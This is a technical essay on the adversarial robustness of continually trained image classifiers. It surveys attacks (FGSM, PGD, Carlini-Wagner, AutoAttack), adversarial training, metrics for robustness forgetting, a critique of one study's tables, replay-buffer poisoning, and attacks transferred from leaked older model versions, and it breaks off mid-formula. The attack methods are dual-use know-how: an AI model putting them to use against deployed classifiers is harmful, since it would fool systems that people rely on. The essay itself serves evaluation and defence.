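# Adversarial robustness of continual learning: how incrementally trained classifiers are fooled, and the boundary, margin and replay defences

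## Incremental classifiers and adversarial examples

Continual learning, or incremental learning, means training one model on a sequence of tasks with little or no access to the data of earlier tasks. A network that trains on something new tends to lose what it had learned before. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone has deliberately made a small change to its input. A network that classifies photographs well will often misclassify them after changes too small for a person to see. Researchers have mostly studied these two failures separately, and *SHIELD* (2025), which presents a defence against both, reports only a few attempts to address them together. The combination creates a new problem, because a classifier can become robust on its early tasks, lose that robustness while it learns later ones, and still score well on ordinary test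 images.

Continual learning is appealing mostly because it could cost less than retraining from scratch. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) write that when new data arrive, practitioners in industry tend to retrain the network from scratch on all their data, because updating it on the new data alone does not work.

### Ten classes, two at a time

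Researchers usually test incremental classifiers on an ordinary image dataset split into parts. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with about 6,000 training images and 1,000 test images per digit. In Split MNIST, a network learns the ten digits in five stages, two at a time, for example 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. In the third stage, it trains on 4s and 5s and sees no earlier digits unless the designer has saved some of their images.

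CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, splits the same way, but here it starts to matter which classes are paired. *Rainbow Memory* (2021) lists three random splits. In one, trucks and automobiles share the first stage. In another, trucks come in the third stage and automobiles in the fifth, so the network has to separate two similar classes without ever having the full data for both at once.

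The problem's difficulty depends largely on what the network must work out at test time. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) distinguish three settings in *Three types of incremental learning*. Here, $\mathcal{X}$ denotes the inputs, $\mathcal{C}$ the stages and $\mathcal{Y}$ the labels within a stage.

- Task-incremental learning, $f:\mathcal{X}\times\mathcal{C}\to\mathcal{Y}$. The network receives the image together with the stage it comes from, and only has to choose between that stage's two digits.
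- Domain-incremental learning, $f:\mathcal{X}\to\mathcal{Y}$. The stage is unknown, but the outputs keep their meaning from one stage to the next. With digits, the question might be "even or odd?" throughout.
- Class-incremental learning, $f:\mathcal{X}\to\mathcal{C}\times\mathcal{Y}$. The stage is unknown and the network must choose among all the digits it has seen so far.

Many papers use "multi-head" for evaluation in which the tester reveals the stage, and "single-head" for evaluation in which the network must choose among all known classes. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) argue that single-head evaluation is more practical because a deployed classifier rarely knows the stage. If each stage adds only one class, revealing the stage also reveals the correct class.

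### Catastrophic forgetting and its remedies

A network trained on each stage in turn, with no other measures, forgets the earlier stages. In the 1980s, Hinton and colleagues guessed that this forgetting might be mild because the many small weight changes of later training would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 showed that they do not cancel out, and the name "catastrophic forgetting" dates from that work. The same network learns all the tasks if their examples arrive mixed together, so the cause is not a lack of capacity. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) argues that training on a new task amounts to an adversarial attack on the knowledge of the old one, because the updates align far more than expected by chance with directions in which the old task's loss rises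 steeply. Unlike the attacks discussed below, which change the network's inputs, this one changes its weights.

Three remedies dominate, and each adds a term to the loss $\ell_{\text{current}}(\theta)$ that the network, with weights $\theta$, minimises on the current stage.

A weight penalty discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks:

$$\ell(\theta)=\ell_{\text{current}}(\theta)+\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^*)$$

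Here $\theta^*$ denotes the weights at the end of the previous stage, and $\Sigma$ estimates how important each weight is. The best-known example, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), estimates importance using the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in a weight would alter the network's output.

Distillation constrains the network's outputs while leaving its weights free. The old network produces class probabilities $p^*$ for an image, and the new network's loss includes a penalty $-\sum_i p_i^*\log p_i$, summed over the old classes, which is smallest when its probabilities $p$ match $p^*$. The designer has to choose the images on which to compare the two networks. Learning without forgetting (LwF) uses the current stage's images, so it doesn't need to store old images, but the current ones may be poor substitutes for them.

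A replay buffer stores a small number of old examples, and training adds the loss on them to the loss on the new data, $\ell=\ell_{\text{current}}+\ell_{\text{replay}}$. Which examples to keep is a recurring question in work on robustness.

The comparison by van de Ven and colleagues shows how much the setting matters. The figures are percentages of unmodified test images classified correctly after the last stage. Split CIFAR-100 has ten stages of ten classes each, and experience replay (the plain form of replay) and iCaRL could each store 100 images per class.

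| Method | Split MNIST, task-incremental | Split MNIST, domain-incremental | Split MNIST, class-incremental | Split CIFAR-100, class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 | 7.7 |
| EWC (weight penalty) | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 | 8.2 |
| LwF (distillation) | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 25.6 |
| Experience replay | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 | 37.6 |
| iCaRL | – | – | 92.5 | 37.8 |
| All data at once | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 49.8 |

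The 19.9% is about what a network would score if it recognised the last two digits and mistook every earlier digit for one of them. EWC scores barely higher, although it comes close to the ceiling when the network is told which stage each test image belongs to. This is probably because EWC can preserve a network's ability to tell 0 from 1 while it learns to tell 2 from 3, but, unlike replay, never trains it to tell 1 from 2.

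Methods combine these remedies, and papers categorise them inconsistently. iCaRL, the baseline on which several robust methods build, stores examples close to the average of their class, trains with distillation, and assigns an image to the class with the nearest average. Dark Experience Replay combines a buffer with distillation. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) groups LwF with the weight penalties, while Khan, Zaidi and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, classify it as a replay method. The robustness literature also includes two smaller families. Architectural methods give each task its own parameters, and projection methods such as GPM restrict the direction of weight updates to reduce interference with earlier tasks.

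### What counts as an adversarial example

Let $g$ be a classifier that computes one score, or logit, $g_k(x)$ for each class $k$ and answers with the highest. Suppose it classifies an image $x$ correctly as class $c$. Following Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, an image $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ with perturbation budget $\epsilon$ if

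$$\arg\max_k g_k(z)\neq c,\qquad d(x,z)\le\epsilon,\qquad z\in[0,1]^d .$$

The last condition requires $z$ to be a valid image, with all $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1. The distance $d(x,z)$ can be defined in different ways. The $L_0$ distance counts the altered pixels, $L_2$ is the Euclidean distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. Most work on continual learning uses $L_\infty$, often with $\epsilon=8/255$, which lets an attacker shift every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 of its 255 steps. None of these distances matches human perception exactly.

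The attacker in this report alters inputs at test time but does not interfere with training, and has full access to the network's weights (a "white-box" attack) unless stated otherwise. Other attackers tamper with the training data or the replay buffer, as in the replay attack of *Amnesia* (2026). A defence against one type of attacker does not necessarily help against the other.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class $t$, which is harder. For an incremental classifier, the target can belong to a different stage from the image, as when an attacker alters a 0 from the first stage so that the network classifies it as a 9. If the tester reveals the stage and that stage has two classes, only one wrong answer is possible, so the two attacks are the same.

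### The standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step. It computes how the loss $L$ changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the true label $y$ with the target label $t$ and subtracts the step. FGSM was built for speed, but with $\epsilon=0.25$ on MNIST it still made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

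Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step at a smaller size $\alpha$, often from a random starting point, and after each step projects the image back into the permitted region around $x$ (the operator $\Pi$):

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

The tester chooses the number and size of the steps. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) used seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, which is a fairly light attack.

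The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, usually shortened to CW, looks for the closest adversarial example it can find instead of spending a fixed budget. In the $L_2$ version, which *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018) writes out, it minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big)$$

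where the $Z_i$ are the logits, $c$ balances closeness against success, and $\kappa$ sets how far the target class must lead. Carlini and Wagner built their attacks to test defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of the first. That defence had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attacks succeeded on every image. Anyone who hopes that the distillation in a continual-learning method will bring robustness as a by-product should keep this case in mind.

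AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these uses the usual cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a ratio of logit differences, so multiplying all logits by a constant does not weaken it. The third attack, FAB, searches for small changes that cross the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the network. An image counts as robustly classified if the network still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran the set on over 50 published classifiers and, in all but two cases, measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. For 13 models, the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training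 data privacy* (2026) still uses it that way.

### Adversarial training

The main defence is to train on adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that most increases the current network's loss, and in the outer minimisation, the defender chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low. No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice the training loop runs PGD on each batch of images and takes an ordinary training step on the altered images. The loop has to generate new examples as the weights change.

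Mądry and colleagues reached over 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest white-box attacks they tried, which was high for the time. They also found that robust classification needs a much larger network than ordinary classification, because the boundary has to stay outside a whole box around each image, which makes its shape more complicated.

In continual learning, the training data at any given stage do not cover $\mathcal{D}$, the data distribution in the formula. The expectation runs over everything the classifier should handle, but the training loop has only the current classes and perhaps a few replayed images. Nothing in the objective protects the region around an old image that is no longer in the training data.

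### Accuracy, robust accuracy and forgetting

Let $a_{k,j}$ be the clean accuracy on task $j$ after stage $k$, that is, the share of unmodified test images of task $j$ that the network classifies correctly. Chaudhry and colleagues define the average accuracy after stage $k$ and the average forgetting as

$$A_k=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_{k,j},\qquad F_k=\frac1{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\Big(\max_{l<k}a_{l,j}-a_{k,j}\Big).$$

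Forgetting is the fall from the best past accuracy on a task, which may not be the accuracy right after learning it. For example, if accuracy on the first task runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 over four stages, forgetting is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, whereas a comparison with the first value would give only 0.2. Some papers also report the average incremental accuracy, the mean of $A_1,\dots,A_k$, which *Feature Aggregation for Efficient Continual Learning of Complex Facial Expressions* (2025) describes as a cumulative view of $A_k$. High accuracy in the early stages, when the problem is still easy, raises this average.

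The robust versions need only one substitution. Let $r_{k,j}$ be the robust accuracy, the share of test images of task $j$ that the network after stage $k$ still classifies correctly under attack with budget $\epsilon$. Then

$$R_k=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}r_{k,j},\qquad F_k^{\text{rob}}=\frac1{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\Big(\max_{l<k}r_{l,j}-r_{k,j}\Big),$$

and $F_k^{\text{rob}}$ measures robustness forgetting. The same move works outside image classification: *CLaaS* (2026) applies a nearly identical forgetting formula to the rate at which a language model withstands adversarial scenarios.

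A measured $r_{k,j}$ is only an upper bound, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Averages can hide opposite behaviours, since a network with 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one with the figures reversed. Low robustness forgetting is of little use on its own, because a classifier that never had any robust accuracy also scores zero. $R_k$ and $F_k^{\text{rob}}$ should therefore be read together, alongside the clean figures. Neither pair should be inferred from the other, even by assuming a trade-off. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) compared average clean and robust performance under two PGD-based tests and found no simple trade-off between them.

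### How robustness can go while accuracy stays

A classifier with two input values can show how clean and robust accuracy diverge. It computes a score $s(x)=w^\top x+b$ and outputs "cat" when the score is positive and "dog" when it is negative. After the first stage, the weights are $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=0$. The input $x=(0.5,\,0.4)$ is a cat, and its score is $1.0-0.4=0.6$, so the output is correct.

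An attacker who may change each value by at most $\epsilon$ does best to lower the first value and raise the second, both by the full amount. The score then falls by $2\epsilon+\epsilon=3\epsilon$. For any linear score the largest possible fall is $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, and as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, FGSM finds exactly this change. The score reaches zero at

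$$\epsilon=\frac{0.6}{3}=0.2,$$

and anything beyond that turns the cat into a dog.

Now suppose that training on a later stage moves the weights to $(3,-2)$ and $b$ to $-0.3$. The score of the same input is $1.5-0.8-0.3=0.4$. It is still positive and the answer is still right. But the absolute weights now add up to 5, so the attacker needs only

$$\epsilon=\frac{0.4}{5}=0.08 .$$

If every cat and dog in the test set behaved like this one, clean accuracy on the task would be 100% before and after, so clean forgetting would be zero. But robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1 would fall from 100% to 0%. Testing at a budget of 0.05 or 0.25 would miss this forgetting, because robust accuracy would be 100% both times at 0.05 and 0% both times at 0.25.

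Two things went wrong in the example. The margin, meaning the lead of the correct class, shrank from 0.6 to 0.4, which by itself would have reduced the safe distance from 0.2 to about 0.13. The sensitivity of the score to its input rose from 3 to 5, which by itself would have reduced it to 0.12. In a network with many classes the margin is $m(x)=z_y(x)-\max_{i\neq y}z_i(x)$, the correct class's logit minus the best rival's, and the distance to the boundary is roughly

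$$\epsilon^*\approx\frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1}.$$

This is only an approximation, since a deep network is not linear and its gradient can change within the budget. It does explain why a large margin alone does not prove robustness. Doubling every weight and the constant $b$ doubles both the margin and the sensitivity without moving the boundary.

The ratio also shows why the ordinary remedies for forgetting can fail to preserve robustness. Replaying the clean cat keeps its score positive, which it already was. Distillation at the clean cat is stricter because it penalises any departure from the score of 0.6, but weights of $(3,-2)$ with $b=-0.1$ give exactly that score. The distillation penalty would then be zero, even though the change needed to fool the classifier would have dropped from 0.2 to 0.12.

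## Measuring how easily an incremental classifier is fooled

Testers attack a large network and count the images it still classifies correctly, because nobody can compute its safe distance exactly in practice. For a classifier with two input values, one line of arithmetic gives that distance.

Khan and colleagues ran the most extensive of the early tests of this kind on continual learning, in a preprint first posted in July 2022 and last revised in October 2023. They attacked eight continual-learning methods and concluded that these methods are unusually vulnerable to adversarial attacks and that older tasks are easier to attack than recent ones. If both were true, incremental training would add to the general fragility of neural networks. Their results show that attackers can fool undefended incremental classifiers, but I don't think they establish either conclusion.

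### Eight methods on handwritten digits

All the experiments use MNIST. Khan and colleagues trained their networks with code that van de Ven and Tolias had published for an earlier comparison of methods, and kept its settings. They repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds, though their plots average ten runs. They generated the attacks with Foolbox, an open-source Python library.

The task-incremental networks learned Split MNIST. The class-incremental network started with two digits and learned one more at each later stage, for nine stages in total. The description of the domain-incremental setting is inconsistent. In one place, the setting has two stages of five digits each, so a network with five outputs has to use the same output for, say, a 0 and a 5. In another, it is permuted MNIST, where every stage contains all ten digits with their pixels shuffled in a new fixed order.

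Seven methods appear in both the task- and the domain-incremental settings:

- EWC, and online EWC, which keeps one running estimate of how important each weight is instead of one estimate per task.
- Synaptic Intelligence (SI), another weight penalty. It rates a weight by how much the weight contributed to lowering the loss during training.
- XdG, or context-dependent gating, which switches off a different set of the network's units for each task.
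- LwF.
- Deep generative replay (DGR), which trains a second network to produce images resembling the old ones and replays those, and a variant that adds distillation.

The eighth method, iCaRL, is the only one in the class-incremental setting, so the study does not compare methods in the setting that matters most for a deployed classifier.

### Are the figures losses or what remains?

Here are the task-incremental results in per cent. Each attack column gives the untargeted figure first and the targeted figure second.

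| Method | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 98.5 | 23.6 / 32.0 | 63.1 / 83.8 | 98.5 / 77.6 |
| Online EWC | 98.2 | 18.9 / 33.2 | 59.3 / 83.0 | 98.6 / 84.4 |
| SI | 87.8 | 23.2 / 35.8 | 62.8 / 78.7 | 87.8 / 68.8 |
| XdG | 84.7 | 32.3 / 36.9 | 84.7 / 66.6 | 84.7 / 66.6 |
| LwF | 99.4 | 14.0 / 34.8 | 70.5 / 91.6 | 99.4 / 83.4 |
| DGR | 99.5 | 53.3 / 34.2 | 81.1 / 92.3 | 99.5 / 82.9 |
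| DGR with distillation | 99.5 | 22.5 / 31.0 | 65.1 / 90.5 | 99.5 / 84.2 |

According to the caption, the attack figures are reductions in accuracy. The untargeted CW column mostly fits this. SI has a clean accuracy of 87.8% and a CW figure of 87.8%, with the same standard deviation, so the attack would have reduced its accuracy to zero. The two figures also match for every other method except online EWC, whose reported reduction of 98.6 points is larger than its clean accuracy of 98.2%, which is impossible if both figures come from the same runs.

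The captions for the other two settings also describe reductions, but there the numbers point the other way.

| Setting and method | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-incremental: EWC | 78.6 | 0.0 / 19.1 | 4.4 / 34.4 | – |
| Online EWC | 78.2 | 0.0 / 19.1 | 4.7 / 34.8 | – |
| SI | 66.3 | 0.1 / 18.9 | 16.4 / 46.4 | – |
| XdG | 67.0 | 0.3 / 18.8 | 11.5 / 40.4 | – |
| LwF | 73.6 | 0.0 / 18.3 | 3.0 / 32.6 | – |
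| DGR | 96.3 | 1.0 / 13.2 | 18.8 / 30.7 | – |
| DGR with distillation | 96.4 | 0.9 / 14.0 | 9.9 / 29.2 | – |
| Class-incremental: iCaRL | 90.4 | 0.5 / 8.8 | 3.7 / 27.8 | 0.1 / 10.0 |

The 0.1% for iCaRL under CW is much more likely to be the accuracy left after the attack than the reduction in accuracy. CW broke defensive distillation on every image, so it is hard to believe that it lowered an undefended network's accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point.

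The targeted figures support this. Suppose an attacker succeeds in making the network answer "7" to every image. The network is then still right about the images that really are 7s. Averaged over all ten possible targets, a perfect targeted attack leaves an accuracy of exactly 10%, and the figure for targeted CW on iCaRL is 10.0%. With five outputs the same argument gives 20%, and in the domain-incremental setting targeted FGSM comes out between 18.3% and 19.1% for five of the seven methods. (This also suggests that the networks learned two stages of five digits, since permuted MNIST has ten outputs and would give about 10%.)

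So the task-incremental CW figures are most likely losses in accuracy, and the domain- and class-incremental figures are most likely the accuracy that remained after the attack. This is an inference from the numbers, and it contradicts two of the three captions.

Even this doesn't explain the whole task-incremental table. Any successful targeted attack makes the network give a wrong answer, so it would also count as a successful untargeted attack. With the same budget, an effective untargeted attack should therefore do at least as much damage. But for EWC, the PGD figures are 63.1 untargeted and 83.8 targeted. If these are losses, the targeted attack did more damage. Khan and colleagues describe targeted attacks as more potent, but targeted attacks are harder to achieve. If the PGD figures are remaining accuracy, their order makes sense, but then the order of the CW figures doesn't. Maybe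 the table mixes two quantities, or maybe the attacks ran with different settings.

It is also unclear what a targeted attack means in this setting, where the network only chooses between two digits.

Whether the task-incremental figures are accuracy losses or remaining accuracy changes which method looks more robust. Under untargeted PGD, the figure is 81.1 for plain DGR and 65.1 for DGR with distillation. If these are losses, 18.4% of images are still classified correctly without distillation and 34.4% with it, so distillation helps a lot. If they are remaining accuracy, distillation hurts, as it seems to in the domain-incremental setting (18.8% without, 9.9% with). I wouldn't use the task-incremental results to choose between methods.

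### A success rate needs a budget

Khan and colleagues do not state the perturbation budget of their attacks. This omission is more serious than the problem with the captions, because without the budget a defender cannot tell how fragile the networks are, however they read the figures.

MNIST pixels have values between 0 and 1. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an attacker can set every pixel to 0.5, which turns every digit into the same grey square. No classifier can do better than chance on these images. A drop to chance would be alarming if the budget were only 0.01.

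CW in its usual form has no fixed perturbation budget, so it will eventually fool almost any classifier that gives more than one answer. Its success against a network on every image therefore gives almost no information about that network's robustness. The useful measure is how far CW had to move the images, for example the median distance, but the study does not report distances.

The domain-incremental results also suggest a problem with the attack settings. With the same budget, PGD should do at least about as much damage as FGSM. But if the figures are remaining accuracy, SI's accuracy was 0.1% under FGSM and 16.4% under PGD. All seven methods show this pattern, and so does iCaRL. The most likely explanation is that PGD had a smaller budget or took too few steps. Ten steps of size 0.01, starting from the original image, cannot move a pixel by more than 0.1, even if the budget allows 0.3.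 The PGD figures therefore probably overstate the networks' robustness.

Finally, adversarial training has worked much better on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly close to black or white, than on colour photographs. Results on MNIST could overstate or understate how easily classifiers are fooled on CIFAR-10 or in malware detection, which Khan and colleagues give as an example of what is at stake.

### Comparing with a network that saw everything at once

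Showing that continual learning makes a classifier more vulnerable requires attacking a classifier trained on all the classes at once for comparison. Khan and colleagues trained no network on all the digits together, so their results can't separate the effect of learning in stages from the fragility of any undefended network.

Mi, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, provide this control on a different dataset. They mainly study defences, but they also trained networks on Split CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples, some in five stages and one on all ten classes at once. They attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD, using step size 2/255 and budget 8/255, and averaged the results over three random seeds. DER stands for Dark Experience Replay, DER++ also uses the true labels of the stored images, and X-DER is a later extension. The buffer size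 is the number of stored images.

| Training | Class-incremental, clean | Class-incremental, robust | Task-incremental, clean | Task-incremental, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes at once | 91.81 | 0.00 | 98.17 | 0.00 |
| In stages, no remedy | 19.66 | 5.17 | 66.84 | 4.44 |
| Experience replay, buffer 200 | 48.80 | 0.27 | 92.89 | 0.01 |
| Experience replay, buffer 5,120 | 83.34 | 0.08 | 96.84 | 0.06 |
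| DER, buffer 5,120 | 83.99 | 0.07 | 95.67 | 0.05 |
| DER++, buffer 5,120 | 85.74 | 1.51 | 96.13 | 0.82 |
| X-DER, buffer 5,120 | 69.93 | 0.21 | 96.94 | 0.13 |

The jointly trained network has the best clean accuracy but a robust accuracy of 0.00%, so a network can fail completely under attack without being trained in stages. Undefended iCaRL also has almost no robust accuracy on CIFAR images, but this table suggests that iCaRL is not the cause.

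The network with no remedy for forgetting has the highest robust accuracy, 5.17% (with a standard deviation of 2.58 points), but it is otherwise useless in the class-incremental setting. It classifies fewer than one in five clean images correctly, presumably because it assigns nearly all of them to the last two classes. Its robust accuracy may be higher because the forgotten classes have such low logits that the attack has few other classes to push an image towards. This result is not good evidence that forgetting protects a classifier.

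These results also don't rule out that incremental training harms robustness, because nearly all these networks have a robust accuracy of about zero, the lowest possible score. Suppose that attackers must change a typical image by 2/255 to fool the jointly trained network but by only 1/255 to fool the incremental one. The incremental network would be twice as fragile, but both would have a robust accuracy of about zero at 8/255. Detecting this difference would require testing smaller budgets or measuring the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

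The claim that incremental training makes classifiers easier to fool has been neither tested nor refuted. It could be true, because later training can shrink margins on old tasks without changing any predictions. But the evidence so far fits the simpler explanation that these networks are easy to fool because no one trained them to resist attacks.

### Are older tasks easier to attack?

Khan and colleagues support their second claim only with plots of each task's accuracy under attack. They don't give a summary measure of how vulnerability changes with a task's age, and there are at least two other explanations for a decline in this accuracy.

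One is ordinary forgetting. Suppose that after the last stage a network classifies 70% of the first task's images correctly, and 35% under attack. For the newest task the figures are 98% and 49%. The old task has a much lower robust accuracy, but in both cases the attack fooled exactly half of the images that the network had got right. To separate the two effects, one can divide the robust accuracy by the clean accuracy, using the quantities defined earlier for task $j$ after stage $k$:

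$$s_{k,j}(\epsilon)=1-\frac{r_{k,j}(\epsilon)}{a_{k,j}}$$

$s_{k,j}$ is the attack's success rate among images that the network classifies correctly without an attack. In the example it is 0.5 for both tasks. If it is higher for older tasks, then age, or something that goes with it, makes images easier to attack. Robust accuracy alone can't show this, but it still matters to someone who depends on the classifier, because it counts every wrong answer, whether or not an attack caused it.

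The other explanation is that tasks differ in difficulty. Khan and colleagues give the task order as 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. With a fixed order, the oldest task is always the same pair of digits, so nobody can tell whether its age or the shape of its digits is responsible. Changing the order between runs would solve this.

Indirect evidence from the undefended networks of Mi and colleagues doesn't suggest much of a gap in robustness between old and new tasks. With experience replay and 200 stored images in the task-incremental setting, robust forgetting is 13.78 points, so robust accuracy on the four earlier tasks averaged about 14% when each was at its peak. At the end, the average over all five tasks is 0.01%, so robust accuracy on the newest task must also be below about 0.1%. The network had lost almost all its robustness, including on the classes it had just learned.

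I wouldn't read too much into this, because averages can't show which early tasks had the 14%, and most of it may have come from the first task, before the network had learned anything else. A real difference between old and new tasks would also be invisible at a budget where everything ends near zero. Still, the result shows that an undefended network can become more fragile over the sequence without its oldest tasks being the weakest.

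### Attacks on what the learner stores

Khan and colleagues call the misclassification of old-task images the formation of "false memories". The phrase is misleading for test-time attacks. These change an input image but not the network's weights, so the network still classifies unmodified images of the same digit as it did before.

The term fits better when the attacker interferes with learning. *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (2020) examines a backdoor attack on EWC, in which an attacker tampers with training data so that the network learns a wrong response and stores it in its weights.

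Guo, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Lifelong Learning Models with Gradient Reversion*, also attacked the learning process. They targeted A-GEM, which stores a small random sample of old examples and, while training on a new task, uses the gradient on those examples to guide the direction of each update. They altered the stored examples and tested whether the network could still learn the sequence of tasks.

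A-GEM still learned well when its memory contained adversarial examples made with FGSM or PGD, and label smoothing (training towards slightly softened labels) reduced the damage further. Gradient reversion, an attack that Guo and colleagues designed for A-GEM, was more effective than either.

It is not very surprising that the standard attacks are weak here. FGSM and PGD search for images that the current network misclassifies. If such an image stays in memory with its correct label, training on it is similar to adversarial training. Mi and colleagues report that adversarial training on the stored examples alone reduces the forgetting of clean data. An attacker who wants to damage future learning needs to optimise for that damage.

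These results are consistent with the near-zero accuracies above, because a network can keep learning normally with altered images in its buffer and still misclassify almost every altered image at test time. The results also show that a network may withstand FGSM and PGD only because those attacks have the wrong objective.

### How to run a sound vulnerability test

The following procedure could test whether an incremental classifier is easy to fool and whether incremental training is the cause.

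1. **Define the attacker and the decision rule.** State what the attacker knows, which answers the network may give, and whether a target can come from another stage. Then attack the rule that the classifier uses in practice. For instance, an attack on the logits of iCaRL's training head may miss weaknesses in its nearest-average rule. XdG needs the right units switched on during the attack. If the attacker only has an earlier version of the network, that calls for a separate test.

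2. **Train a control.** Use the same architecture and train it on all the data at once. For results partway through the sequence, the control should have the same classes as the incremental network. After three stages of Split MNIST, that means a network trained jointly on the digits 0 to 5, since choosing among ten digits is a harder problem.

3. **Test a range of budgets.** On CIFAR-10 one might use 0.5/255, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The curve at zero should reproduce the clean accuracy, and with very large budgets it should fall to chance or below. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the attack. Where the incremental network and the control separate, the gap measures what incremental training cost. It helps to compare them on images that both classify correctly.

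4. **Make sure the attack is strong enough.** PGD should do at least as well as FGSM at the same budget, and doubling the number of steps should make little difference. If accuracy keeps falling, PGD hadn't finished. After that, run AutoAttack, and write an attack for any special mechanism of the method.

5. **Attack every task after every stage.** With $K$ stages this takes $K(K+1)/2$ measurements, so 15 for Split CIFAR-10. Each task has 2,000 test images, and 20 steps of PGD on all of them come to 600,000 gradient computations over the whole sequence. This is affordable. Training for 50 epochs per stage on 10,000 new images, as Mi and colleagues did for experience replay, takes 2.5 million before counting any replayed images. A single average at the end would be cheaper, but it can't show when a task lost its robustness.

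6. **Change the order of the tasks between runs.** Each group of classes should sometimes come first and sometimes last. Several seeds with one fixed order only measure the noise in training.

7. **Report what remains.** Give the clean accuracy, the robust accuracy and the success rate $s_{k,j}$ for each task, along with the budget, the distance measure, the step size and the number of steps. For CW, report the distances. Anyone can subtract two accuracies to obtain a loss, but a number that might be either one is of little use.

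## Testing with attacks made on an earlier version of the model

The tests so far give the attacker the network's current weights. In practice, those weights may be secret while an older copy has leaked or remains on devices that never received the update. An incremental classifier produces a new version at every stage, and anyone who holds an old version can prepare altered images against it and submit them to the current one. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who obtains a deployed model through a server breach or an insider and has only retired versions to work with once the owner replaces it.

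An attack made on an earlier version of the model can't do more damage than a perfect attack on the current weights. It doesn't change the worst case for an undefended network whose robust accuracy is already near zero, but it matters to a defender who relies on keeping the weights secret.

### Why an old attack can still work

In the earlier two-value example, the cat's score fell from 0.6 to 0.4 when the weights moved from $(2,-1)$ to $(3,-2)$. An attacker who has only the old version lowers the first value and raises the second, by 0.1 each. The old score falls to 0.3, so the old version still classifies the input as a cat, but the new score falls to −0.1, so the new version classifies it as a dog. The attack therefore fools only the new version, even though it was made using the old one. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) documents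 such cases in image classifiers, even where the update improved robustness overall.

If training had moved the weights to $(1,2)$ with $b=-0.9$, the clean input would also score 0.4, but the same altered input would score 0.5. The old attack would move the input away from the decision boundary, although a new attack would need a change of only about 0.13.

To a first approximation, two quantities decide the outcome. Let $g_i$ and $g_j$ be the gradients of the margin at $x$ for the old version $i$ and the current version $j$. The old attack shifts the input by $-\epsilon\operatorname{sign}(g_i)$, so it fools the current version once the budget exceeds

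$$\epsilon_{i\to j}\approx\frac{\epsilon^*_j}{\rho_{ij}},\qquad \rho_{ij}=\frac{g_j^\top\operatorname{sign}(g_i)}{\|g_j\|_1},$$

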